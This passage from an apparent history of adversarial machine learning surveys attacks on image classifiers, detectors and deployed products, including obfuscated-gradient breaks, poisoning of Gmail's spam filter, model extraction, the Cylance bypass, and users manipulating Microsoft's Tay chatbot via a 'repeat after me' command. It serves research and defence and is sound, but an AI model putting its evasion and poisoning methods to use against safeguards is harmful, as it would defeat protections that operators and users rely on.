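Szegedy and colleagues had also added a distance and a penalty for the wrong answer, but their penalty was the network's ordinary training loss. Carlini and Wagner's penalty, f, uses the logits. If a picture of a 7 has a logit of 12 for "7" and 5 for "1", then f is 7 for an attacker who wants a "1". It falls to 0 exactly when the label changes. With κ set to 0, f falls no further, so the search then only has to make the change smaller. With κ set to 20, f keeps falling until "1" leads by 20, which gives an adversarial example that the network gets wrong with high confidence.

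Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties in their attack, and the best found changes about a third the size of those found by the worst. Penalties based on probabilities did badly because their gradient can be about 500,000 times larger near the wrong label than at the original picture, so no single value of c, the weight on the penalty, suits both places. A c large enough to get the search moving makes it ignore the size of the change later. Logits, the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities, change at a much steadier rate, so a simple search over c works.

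The attack succeeded on every picture tested on distilled networks, though it needed somewhat larger changes than on ordinary ones. The average Euclidean length of the changes rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 colour values alters each by less than 3 of 255 brightness levels.

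Carlini and Wagner also repeated an experiment that had seemed to support distillation. On images of digits, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 to 100 had cut an older attack's success rate from 91% to 24% to 0.5%. Under the new attack, the size of the change needed to fool the network had no relation to the temperature (the correlation was −0.05), so raising the temperature had only made the older attack fail more often.

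Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the defended network's gradient. They made adversarial examples against an ordinary network and tried them on the distilled one. Examples that only just fooled the first network often failed on the second, but nearly all of them transferred when κ, which sets how confidently the first network must misclassify an example, was 40. They recommended testing any new defence this way, since hiding a network's gradient does not stop an attacker who does not use it.

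### Ten detectors

Because classifying altered pictures correctly proved hard, several groups tried only to detect them, so that a system could refuse to answer. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such detectors from seven papers. For each, they considered an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew only its type, and one who knew everything about it.

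Some detectors failed even against the first attacker, because their designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector examined the network's inner layers and caught 99% of pictures altered by simple methods. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 28% of unaltered ones.

Like the backbone-network detector, another detector used principal component analysis. Altered digits varied unusually strongly along directions in which real digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to how the digit collection was made. Its pictures have a border that is almost always black, and an attack that ignores this leaves faint marks there. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the detector could not tell altered ones from real ones.

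To test an attacker who knows how the detector works, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and its detector as a single classifier. If the original had ten classes, the combined version had an eleventh, "adversarial", which it chose whenever the detector would flag the picture. An attack that made the combined classifier wrongly answer "cat" therefore fooled both the original classifier and the detector. Against one detector that had caught 98% of altered digits, this attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the images rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

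In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all of them. Five detectors made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

### Three ways to hide a gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers accepted by ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed some resistance to an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning that their defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

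**Shattered gradients.** Some defences include a step with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces a pixel's brightness with a row of ten yes-or-no values, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.69 gives the same row, so the gradient is 0, and past 0.70 the row jumps to 1111111000. Athalye and colleagues got around this with a technique they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. They ran the picture through the real defence but replaced the jump with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. For defences such as JPEG compression, whose output is nearly the same as the original picture, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the defence did nothing.

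**Random gradients.** Other defences change the picture or the network at random each time. One enlarged a 299-pixel-wide picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 arrangements. An attack calculated for one arrangement often fails on the next. This defence came second in a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, where the attackers could not tailor their attacks to it. Its designers thought that attacking a much larger set of arrangements than they had tried would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over only a random sample of arrangements at each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation, and found changes to the picture that worked on nearly any arrangement.

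**Vanishing and exploding gradients.** A third group of defences runs the picture through a long chain of calculations before classifying it, for instance to replace it with a similar but more typical picture. If each of 50 steps halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it is left at the end, and if each step doubles it, it grows by a factor of 10¹⁵. An attacker can get round this by describing the picture with other variables, chosen so that the chain leaves every picture they can produce unchanged. The attacker then searches over those variables and can leave the chain out of the gradient calculation.

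| Defence | How it hid the gradient | Accuracy under its designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random enlargement and placement | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
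| PixelDefend, which replaces a picture with a more typical one | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

The rows use different image datasets and different limits, so only the last two columns within a row can be compared. Athalye and colleagues counted six of the seven defences as completely broken and one as partly broken. The partly broken defence, which used a generative network to redraw digits, still got 55% right. Their theoretical attack should have reduced this to 0%, but the defence redrew digits too imprecisely for it to work as planned.

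They also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient:

- a single large step does better than many small ones;
- an attack without access to the model does better than one with access;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses;
- a larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

The designers of thermometer encoding had published results that showed the second sign. Their network was 80% accurate against their own white-box attack but 67% accurate against adversarial examples made for another model, although an attacker who knows more should never do worse. Other researchers then began to treat a defence with none of the five signs as sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that the signs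 do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had said in 2018.

By 2020, most designers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks of their own. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry tested 13 defences published at leading conferences and broke all of them. They needed different methods for different defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Adversarial training

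Two of the nine ICLR papers did not hide the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy that either had claimed. Both used adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried with single-step attacks. The stronger version came from Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT, who wrote it as a minimax problem like those of robust optimisation:

choose the weights θ to minimise the average, over training examples (x, y), of the largest loss(x + δ, y; θ) for any δ that changes each input value by at most ε.

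To find the largest loss, Mądry's group used projected gradient descent, which repeats three steps:

1. compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture;
2. move every input value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss;
3. pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit.

With a limit of 8 brightness levels and steps of 2, a value that starts at 100 can move to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The attack pulls any further increase back to 108 until the gradient changes sign. Biggio and colleagues had pulled their PDF files back to the permitted distance in the same way. The training program then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered picture correctly, and repeats this for every batch of pictures. If the search is strong enough, the network can't lower its loss just by making a weak attack fail.

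On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8 of 255 levels), Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for a network with adversarial training. Adding PixelDefend gave no extra protection. The thermometer network in the table also used adversarial training but scored only 30%, because its designers had trained it against their own weaker attack.

The first of adversarial training's three drawbacks is computing time, since ten search steps add about ten gradient calculations to each update of the weights. Using a single step is much faster but can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes networks that classified 84.89% of unaltered photographs correctly after single-step training, but none under a strong attack.

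The second limitation is that a network trained against small changes to every input value gains only limited resistance to changes measured in other ways.

Defended networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures. Mądry's network got about 87% of them right, against about 95% for the same design with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones. On average, the defended networks were 7.59 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 12.01 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, which gets 99.5% right.

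### Defences with a proof

Adversarial training has survived many attacks, but nobody has proved that a stronger one won't break it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Szegedy and colleagues calculated layer-by-layer bounds, but these were too loose to give such a proof. Athalye and colleagues left two ICLR papers with proofs out of their evaluation, because a better attack cannot refute a correct proof.

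Randomised smoothing is the certified method that works best on large networks. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact guarantee in 2019.

Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 for each colour value, and that the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "dog". An opponent who shifts the original picture shifts all the copies with it, and wants the share of "dog" to fall below 50%. The network most favourable to him is one with a flat boundary, directly across his path. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie below 1.28 standard deviations, so a flat boundary with 90% of the copies on the "dog" side is 1.28σ from the picture. He has to move the whole distance to bring the share down to 50%. The certified radius is therefore

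R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. No change with a Euclidean length below 0.64 can alter the answer, however the attacker finds it.

The random enlargement defence also used randomness, but its designers had shown only that their own attacks failed against it. Smoothing's guarantee depends on the winning class's share of the votes, so it holds even if an attacker can find the gradient.

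The guarantee covers only small changes. A change of Euclidean length 0.64, spread evenly over every value in a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each value by only about 2.9 brightness levels, well short of the usual limit of 8. More noise would enlarge the radius but make the pictures harder to classify. The system also has to estimate the share from a finite number of copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, it can be 99.9% confident only that the true share is above 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 here. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify 49% of pictures against changes of length 0.5.

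### A common test

Until 2020, each group chose its own attack, number of steps and step size, so two defences with the same reported accuracy could differ greatly in strength. That year Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) lists the four. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that use different losses and adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs no gradient. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

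A defence's score can vary widely with the attack used to test it. In 2025 experiments on single-step training, one improved method scored 51.31% under a 50-step gradient attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

Croce, Hein and others then set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack. It accepts only networks that have usable gradients, give the same output for the same input and do not run a search to produce that output. These rules correspond to the three forms of gradient hiding. They also exclude randomised smoothing, which needs a different kind of test. AutoAttack is automatic and designers could learn to defeat it specifically, so the organisers also ask outsiders for adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack's results suggest that it has overestimated a network's robustness.

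The table shows strong CIFAR-10 results by year of publication, against attacks that can change each input value by at most 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports the 2020 and 2021 figures from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard.

| Year | Accuracy under attack | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47% | Athalye and colleagues, with their own attack at 0.031 |
| 2019 | 59.53% | RobustBench |
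| 2020 | 65.87% | *Auto-ART* |
| 2021 | 66.10% | *Auto-ART* |
| 2024 | 75.28% | Bunzel |

Much of the improvement came from larger networks and more training pictures, first unlabelled photographs and later millions of artificial images. The 2024 result also used *MeanSparse* (2024), a method applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features around their average. That network was still the most robust in Bunzel's comparison of July 2026. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, but an attacker can fool it on about a quarter of pictures by making changes that are hard to see.

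There is some evidence that weaknesses in AutoAttack do not explain these figures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a separate attack, derived from a different formulation of adversarial training, that gave almost the same accuracies on the leading RobustBench networks. But both attacks rely mostly on gradients, so they could miss the same adversarial examples.

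### Why designers overestimated their defences

A poor search for adversarial examples makes a network look more secure than it is, as had happened with the PDF detectors. Carlini and Wagner ran into this themselves with one of the ten detectors, which switched off random parts of the network, classified the picture 30 times and raised an alarm if the answers varied. The detector still caught 60% of the digits altered by their usual combined attack, a result that a designer might reasonably have published. They then noticed that the detector used probabilities instead of logits, which left their search without a suitable value of c. They wrote a different loss and got past it.

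Attackers also have an easier task because, as Athalye and colleagues observed, one successful method is enough to break a defence, while its designer has to show that no method works. Several designers had tested their defences only weakly. One defence randomly switched off units, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step, computed for one random draw. An attack that took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten draws reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

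Designers could also overstate a defence's accuracy by reporting only the result of the strongest attack. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 40 of 100 pictures. The accuracy under either attack is 60%, but if they succeed on entirely different pictures, someone who can try both will fool the network on 80, and the accuracy is 20%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommended taking the best attack for each picture, as AutoAttack later did. They also recommended that designers run a final adaptive attack after any change to the defence. Designers of defences for language models later repeated many of the same mistakes.

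### Whether a limited defence is worth having

A common reply is that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable, because real attackers have limited time, skill and knowledge. Some of the broken defences made attacks harder. One detector forced Carlini and Wagner to increase the average change to an image of a digit from 2.05 to 3.81, where people could begin to notice it. Another defence rebuilt pictures from patches, and its designers suggested to Athalye and colleagues that it might hold up better if attackers did not know exactly how it chose the patches.

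Athalye and colleagues rejected the version of this argument based on computing time. If finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds for one network and one second for another, they said, the first is no more robust. They were right about robustness, which concerns whether such examples exist. But an operator may still have reason to pay for a defence that slows attacks, because an attacker who needs millions of successes, as CAPTCHA breakers do, cares about the price of each one.

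A defence that slows attackers down is an obstacle to bulk attacks if they must run a long search for each picture. But most of the difficulty in breaking defensive distillation lay in finding out why the old attacks failed, and Carlini and Wagner published the answer and their code. After that, anyone could attack a distilled network in minutes, or make high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and use them against the distilled one.

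## Attacks on systems in use before 2022

Carlini and Wagner broke research models that nobody relied on, but by then people had been attacking learned systems in daily use for years. Some attackers were wrongdoers who wanted money, influence or amusement. Others were researchers who attacked live products to show that it was possible, then published what they had done. In many of the best-known examples of adversarial machine learning, however, researchers attacked their own models in a laboratory, and later writers described the results as if they had happened to products.

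### Attacks by wrongdoers

Web publishers have long tried to mislead search engines. Some filled their pages with popular search terms, and others set up networks of sites that linked to one another, because search engines treat links as recommendations. Publishers also used cloaking, which meant showing the search engine's program a different page from the one visitors saw. Anyone who could publish a page could try these tricks and check its position in the results, without knowing the ranking formula. In 2000 AltaVista's Andrei Broder coined the term "adversarial information retrieval" for the study of such manipulation. Search engines responded by adjusting their formulas and demoting offenders, and publishers adapted.

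Ratings are just as easy to manipulate. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) described attacks he had dealt with while fighting abuse at Google. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores to try to push it down the rankings. Bursztein advised companies never to let user feedback trigger a penalty directly, because people will use feedback against competitors and enemies.

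One spammer noticed that when an email contained several attachments of the same kind, Gmail displayed only the last. He put a list of reputable web domains in the first attachment, where Gmail's spam filter would read it but the recipient would not. This was a good-word attack with the good words hidden, much like the white text on a white background that spammers used in 2003.

The other attack was poisoning, in which spammers corrupted the filter's training data. Advanced spammer groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam", and Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In the five-word filter, only 5 of the 1,000 legitimate training messages contain "pills". Suppose a spammer sends 95 messages containing only that word to accounts he controls and reports them all as legitimate, so that they make up 4.5% of the training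 data. The word now appears in 100 of 1,095 legitimate messages, nearly the same share as in spam, and its weight falls from +3.0 to about +0.1.

Bursztein did not say whether any of the four attempts shifted Gmail's filter. He recommended limiting how many examples each user can contribute. With a limit of five per account, the spammer in the example would need 19 accounts. He also recommended running the old and new filters on the same mail before release and requiring the new one to classify a fixed set of curated examples correctly. These checks resemble Nelson and colleagues' Reject On Negative Impact, but they test the whole retrained filter instead of one message at a time.

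In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, which anyone could talk to on Twitter and two messaging services. Within a day it was praising Hitler and abusing feminists. Microsoft suspended Tay's Twitter account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by "a subset of people". It said in a statement, also in the database, that it had tested Tay with filters and user studies before the release.

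Tay was only partly a case of poisoning, though people often cite it as one. It appears as "Tay Poisoning" in an early list of cases from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE (Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page* reproduces the list). Tay did pick up language from its users, but CNN (2016) reported that it would also repeat whatever anyone typed after the words "repeat after me", which required no learning. Other users got Tay to agree with hateful statements, and it is unclear how much of the rest of its output came from its training on conversations.

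The evidence of poisoning is also incomplete in a case involving antivirus companies. Christiaan Beek, a researcher at the security company McAfee, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Somebody had uploaded many samples within a short time to VirusTotal, a site where antivirus companies share suspicious files. The samples had the same compile time and 74% to 98% of their code in common. The uploader had apparently produced the others from one real sample using metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code automatically. Some of the variants would not run, but several companies still classified them as ransomware.

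MITRE concluded that the uploads had poisoned the companies' models, according to a copy of its text on the code-hosting site Hack Liberty. MITRE's account cited only Beek. The mislabelled files would matter if they taught a detector to associate meaningless code with ransomware, so that it later blocked harmless programs or missed real ransomware. A wrong label on a broken file doesn't show that this happened. The attacker remains unknown. *VirusTotal Poisoning*, on PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, classes the case as an incident rather than an exercise.

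The largest reported loss came from fraud against face verification. From 2018, two people in China impersonated others to the Shanghai tax authority's system, set up a fake company and sent invoices to supposed customers. They collected $77 million, according to the AI vulnerability database AVID (2023). They passed the face check by generating video of the people they impersonated and using a virtual camera app to feed it to the system in place of live images, according to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*.

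AVID files the fraud under "Adversarial Example", and MITRE calls it an "adversarial attack", but it did not involve an altered or misclassified picture in the narrower sense used in research. The video showed the victim's face, so a model that matched it to the victim did so correctly. The system was wrong to treat the video as coming from a camera pointed at a person. A more accurate face recogniser would have made the same mistake.

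### Demonstrations on live products

In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a public website that scored uploaded PDF files for signs of malicious content. They did not have its model, but they could train a substitute because PDFrate's designers had published descriptions of the features. They hid extra content in a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate's parser read. PDFrate used a random forest, a group of decision trees whose output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so for one attack they computed gradients on a support vector machine. In another, they copied the features of harmless files. Even simple attacks lowered PDFrate's scores substantially. PDFrate's designers had proposed a defence, but it worked only against the exact attack it was designed for.

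Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues showed that ordinary customers of paid prediction services could copy the models behind them. They tested Amazon's machine learning service and a smaller rival, BigML. Many services returned a probability along with each label, and for a model that adds up weights, these probabilities reveal almost the whole model. Suppose a provider offered the five-word filter as a service. It would give a message containing only "free" a spam probability of 0.881, and the natural logarithm of 0.881/0.119 is 2.0, the word's weight. An attacker could recover the whole filter with six queries, one for each word and one empty message. Lowd and Meek's attacker learned only whether a message got through, so it needed far more queries and still learned much less about the filter.

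Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries in about 70 seconds, and decision trees on BigML with 1,000 to 4,000 queries. Withholding probabilities from the services' responses made copying slower but did not prevent it. An attacker with a copy can make further predictions without paying the fee, and can use the copy as a surrogate for developing attacks on the original model.

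Will Pearce and Nick Landers used a copy in this way against the email security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint's software wrote its scores into each message's headers, and some customers' mail servers included those headers when they returned undeliverable messages to the sender. Pearce and Landers's code repository, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), describes how they collected the scored messages and trained a copycat model on them. They presented the work at the security conference DerbyCon in September 2019, in a talk called *42*. The copy was a neural network that used only which words a message contained to predict a score from 1 to 999, where higher meant safer. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised the score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it.

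According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, emails written with these words then got better scores from the real product and so bypassed it. Proofpoint disputed the claim of a bypass. Its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) said that the copied score was an intermediate value that did not itself decide whether to block a message. It added that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also used a newer engine, which adjusted to each recipient. Proofpoint rated the flaw as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. Neither side reported what share of the messages with better scores was delivered. Proofpoint still advised customers to stop sending bounce messages for invalid addresses, as Graham-Cumming had advised the owners of spam filters more than a decade earlier.

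Some demonstrations did not require a copy of the target model. In 2017 Google released Perspective, a service that helps websites moderate discussions by scoring how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Hosseini and colleagues at the University of Washington tested it by changing the offending words in abusive sentences. A comment on climate change that ended by calling the reader an idiot scored 84%. When they spelled the word "idiiot", the score fell to 20%, though any reader would still understand the insult. Spammers had discovered fifteen years earlier that misspelling words helped them evade filters. Adding "not" to an abusive sentence often left its score high even though it reversed the meaning.

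### The Cylance bypass

The antivirus company Cylance, which belonged to BlackBerry, sold a product that used a neural network in place of the usual signatures. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how a small Australian security firm defeated it. Skylight had the product on its own machines and took it apart in several steps:

1. It turned on detailed logging, which recorded a score for every file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless.
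2. It found the function that calculated the score and wrote a small program that called it directly, so it could test any file.
3. It traced how the product turned a file into 7,000 features, and saw that many of them depended only on which strings of text the file contained.
4. It found a second mechanism that could overrule the network for a few dozen approved families of programs. One of the entries bore the name of an online game, Rocket League.

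Skylight guessed that Cylance had retrained its network to accept the game, and that the network might therefore favour the game's strings. The researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of strings from it and added them to the end of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. The added text did not change what Mimikatz did, but it raised the network's score for the program from −852 to 999.

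They then kept only the 60 kilobytes of strings that Cylance's model recognised. Adding these to the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 got all ten past the product. In a larger test they added the strings several times over, and the product accepted 340 of 384 malicious files, or 88.54%. They could have computed a gradient, but the first thing they tried worked. The commercial neural network was easier to fool in this way than Šrndić and Laskov's research PDF detector, against which copying the contents of one harmless file had failed in 2013.

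Cylance learned of the attack on 18 July 2019, the day Skylight published it, and some commentators objected that Skylight had given no warning. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, noted that most researchers tell the vendor first. Cylance released a patch within three days. It removed the most easily manipulated features, added checks for tampering and changed the model so that a few features could not dominate. Cylance also disputed the term "universal bypass", as SC Media reported, and put the attack's success rate in its own tests at 50%.

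In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center, the software security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that the attack took little effort at either success rate and that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It recommended keeping signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated", but in September Skylight Cyber found that the strings still worked against the home edition. Skylight Cyber could not check the business edition, which Cylance said it had fixed.

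### The tape on the speed-limit sign

In February 2020 McAfee published the demonstration that has probably had the most press coverage. The researchers attacked the camera system that Mobileye had supplied for Tesla cars built up to 2016. They had no access to Mobileye's model, so they used a webcam and a sign classifier of their own to design four stickers that made the classifier misread a 35 mph speed-limit sign. When they showed a Tesla a sign with the same stickers, its camera read 85. The error persisted as they removed stickers, and in the end they needed only a two-inch strip of black electrical tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

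The car's cruise control could take its speed from the sign, so the car began to accelerate when the driver double-tapped the lever to turn cruise control on. The driver braked well before 85, and Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, noted that the test ended at 50 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* had reported that the cars sped up by 50 mph. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 vulnerable Teslas had been built. Cruise control also slows for a vehicle ahead, so the tape could not make a car drive into stopped traffic.

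McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the attack more than 90 days before publishing. Neither planned to fix the older cars, and newer Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras. In a brief test, the attack did not fool a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest system. Mobileye argued that a person could misread the sign too and that the camera was there to assist a driver (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). McAfee called the work "highly academic".

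### Laboratory results told as attacks

McAfee had started by repeating a 2017 study in which Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, which made a network read it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. MIT Technology Review described this as tricking "a self-driving car". The study used sign classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves. They filmed signs from a moving car, but a person drove it and the classifier's output did not affect the driving. Beene described the target more accurately, as a computer vision system. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, a 2021 survey by Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, departed further from the study by citing it beside the example of terrorists who tamper with cars' pedestrian detection.

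In 2017 Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture that made an image network label it a rifle from almost any angle. The network was Inception-v3, which Google had published for anyone to download, so the researchers could compute its gradient on their own computers. Later accounts sometimes describe this as an attack on Google's object recognition, but the researchers attacked the published network rather than a Google product. Such experiments are good evidence that a physical object can mislead a network from many viewpoints. They don't show how a complete product would respond, since it may combine several pictures, a map and other sensors.

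### How the attackers worked

The table sorts the live cases by their main method. McAfee appears twice because it used different methods for the stickers and the tape. It did not publish exactly how it designed the stickers, but the image attacks it set out to reproduce mostly used gradients.

| Method | Wrongdoers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | None known | PDFrate; probably McAfee's stickers |
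| Trial and error, or a quirk in how the product read its input | Search ranking; Gmail's hidden attachment | Perspective; McAfee's tape |
| Copying the model or taking it apart | None known | Amazon and BigML; Proofpoint; Cylance |
| False reports, ratings or samples | Gmail; app ratings; ransomware variants | None |
| Going round the model | Tay's repeat command; the virtual camera | None |

At most two of the 13 attacks used gradients, and both were demonstrations. One reason is that programs are harder to alter than images. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that an attacker can slightly change the colour of any pixel and still have a valid picture, but changing one byte of a malicious program may break it. There is also no small step between an instruction to write a file and one to read it. Criminals also had little need for gradients because they could buy ways to evade detection.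 According to Bursztein, some underground services tested customers' files against every antivirus program, and others disguised files until none of the programs detected them, and offered a warranty.

The table probably understates how often malicious attackers used sophisticated methods. The operator of a spam filter sees only the finished message and cannot tell whether the sender chose its words by calculation or by guesswork, and an attacker who copies a model by querying it looks like an ordinary customer.

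### What incident collections can show

The published cases are mostly those that someone had a reason to publish. Researchers benefit from reporting successful attacks and seldom report failed ones. Malicious attackers keep quiet, and companies that have lost money to them may also prefer not to disclose it. Bursztein's account of Gmail is unusual because it came from a defender.

ATLAS has the same bias. Its early list contained 11 cases, and the introduction said that such attacks "are being seen in-the-wild". Only Tay, the ransomware samples and the tax fraud clearly involved wrongdoers. The others included Cylance, Proofpoint and several exercises by red teams, which attack systems with the approval of the system's owner or their own employer. In PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, for instance, a red team with access to the target model and its data prepared adversarial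 inputs offline and used them successfully on the live service. An outside attacker would rarely start with that access. MITRE's own team tested a commercial face identification service, a case that PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* labels as an exercise.

The early list had no search engine manipulation, probably the most common attack, and nothing on Gmail, although Bursztein had described both attacks on it in 2018. By 2025 ATLAS had accepted only 31 cases in five years, according to Trend Micro, a security company that was announcing its own contribution. Vendors also supply cases about the threats they sell protection against. In December 2025 ATLAS published one from the biometrics company iProov about fooling remote identity checks with face-swapping software and a virtual camera. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*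 (Mitchell, 2025) reports that iProov's staff carried out the attack in a test environment.

A collection like this can show that an attack is possible and record its steps in enough detail for a defender to check for the same weakness. The number of entries cannot show how often attacks happen, because nobody knows how many failed or went unnoticed or unreported. Several collections are not independent sources either, since they can record the same attack. The tax fraud, committed by two people, appears in both ATLAS and AVID, and MITRE's fact sheet also cites it as evidence of the cost of attacks on AI.

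## How security and machine learning researchers came together

Few known attacks on live products used gradients, yet gradient-based methods dominated research on adversarial examples. The mismatch goes back to two groups who studied the same failures for different reasons. Security researchers wanted to know what an attacker could achieve against a spam filter or malware detector, while machine learning researchers wanted to know why accurate networks changed their answers after tiny changes to the input.

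Each group mostly published at its own conferences, so machine learning researchers rediscovered methods that security researchers already had. Biggio and Roli's examples are preparing an attack on a surrogate model and repeatedly following a gradient while staying within a limit. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues used attacks prepared on a surrogate model to break defensive distillation, a defense they had proposed.

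### Meeting places

The first meetings grew out of computer security. In 2007 NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, held a workshop on learning in adversarial environments, and the journal *Machine Learning* followed with a special issue. AISec, a yearly workshop on artificial intelligence and security, began in 2008 alongside a large computer security conference. Researchers also met at a workshop at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, which Biggio and Roli date to 2013.

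After 2014, many more papers appeared at machine learning conferences, including the nine defences at ICLR 2018 that Athalye and colleagues examined. Security researchers set up workshops on deep learning. At one of these, in 2018, Carlini and Wagner presented a recording that people hear as "without the dataset the article is useless" but a speech-to-text network transcribes as "okay google browse to evil dot com". The subject got its own conference in February 2023, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), in Raleigh, North Carolina.

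Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the preprint site arXiv in the two years before their survey. Nicholas Carlini kept a fuller list of papers on adversarial examples. The list had more than 1,000 papers, according to his reading guide (Carlini, 2018), which he last updated in November 2019. It had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

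A laboratory at Waseda University has continued the list with a classifier that adds up word weights, much as the early spam filters did. By 1 September 2026 the laboratory had found another 2,806 papers, about 240 a month. The two counts are not strictly comparable, because the classifier keeps every paper it scores at 40% or more and may include some that Carlini would have left out.

### The smallest change or the most confident error

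Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an input that would fool a network, which suited a study of how sensitive networks are. Many later papers used the size of that change to judge security. Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception about evasion attacks, because an attacker who can change an input by more than the minimum needed to fool the network usually will.

A hypothetical classifier shows why the choice matters. It correctly labels 100 test pictures. The smallest change that fools it is 1 unit for 20 of them, 2 units for another 20, and so on up to 5 units. Two attackers have only an imperfect copy of the classifier. In each group of 20, the copy's boundary is half a unit too near for ten pictures and half a unit too far for the other ten. The cautious attacker stops as soon as the copy mislabels the picture, while the confident attacker keeps going in the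 same direction until the change reaches the size limit.

| Limit on the change | Still correct against the cautious attacker | Still correct against the confident attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 80 |
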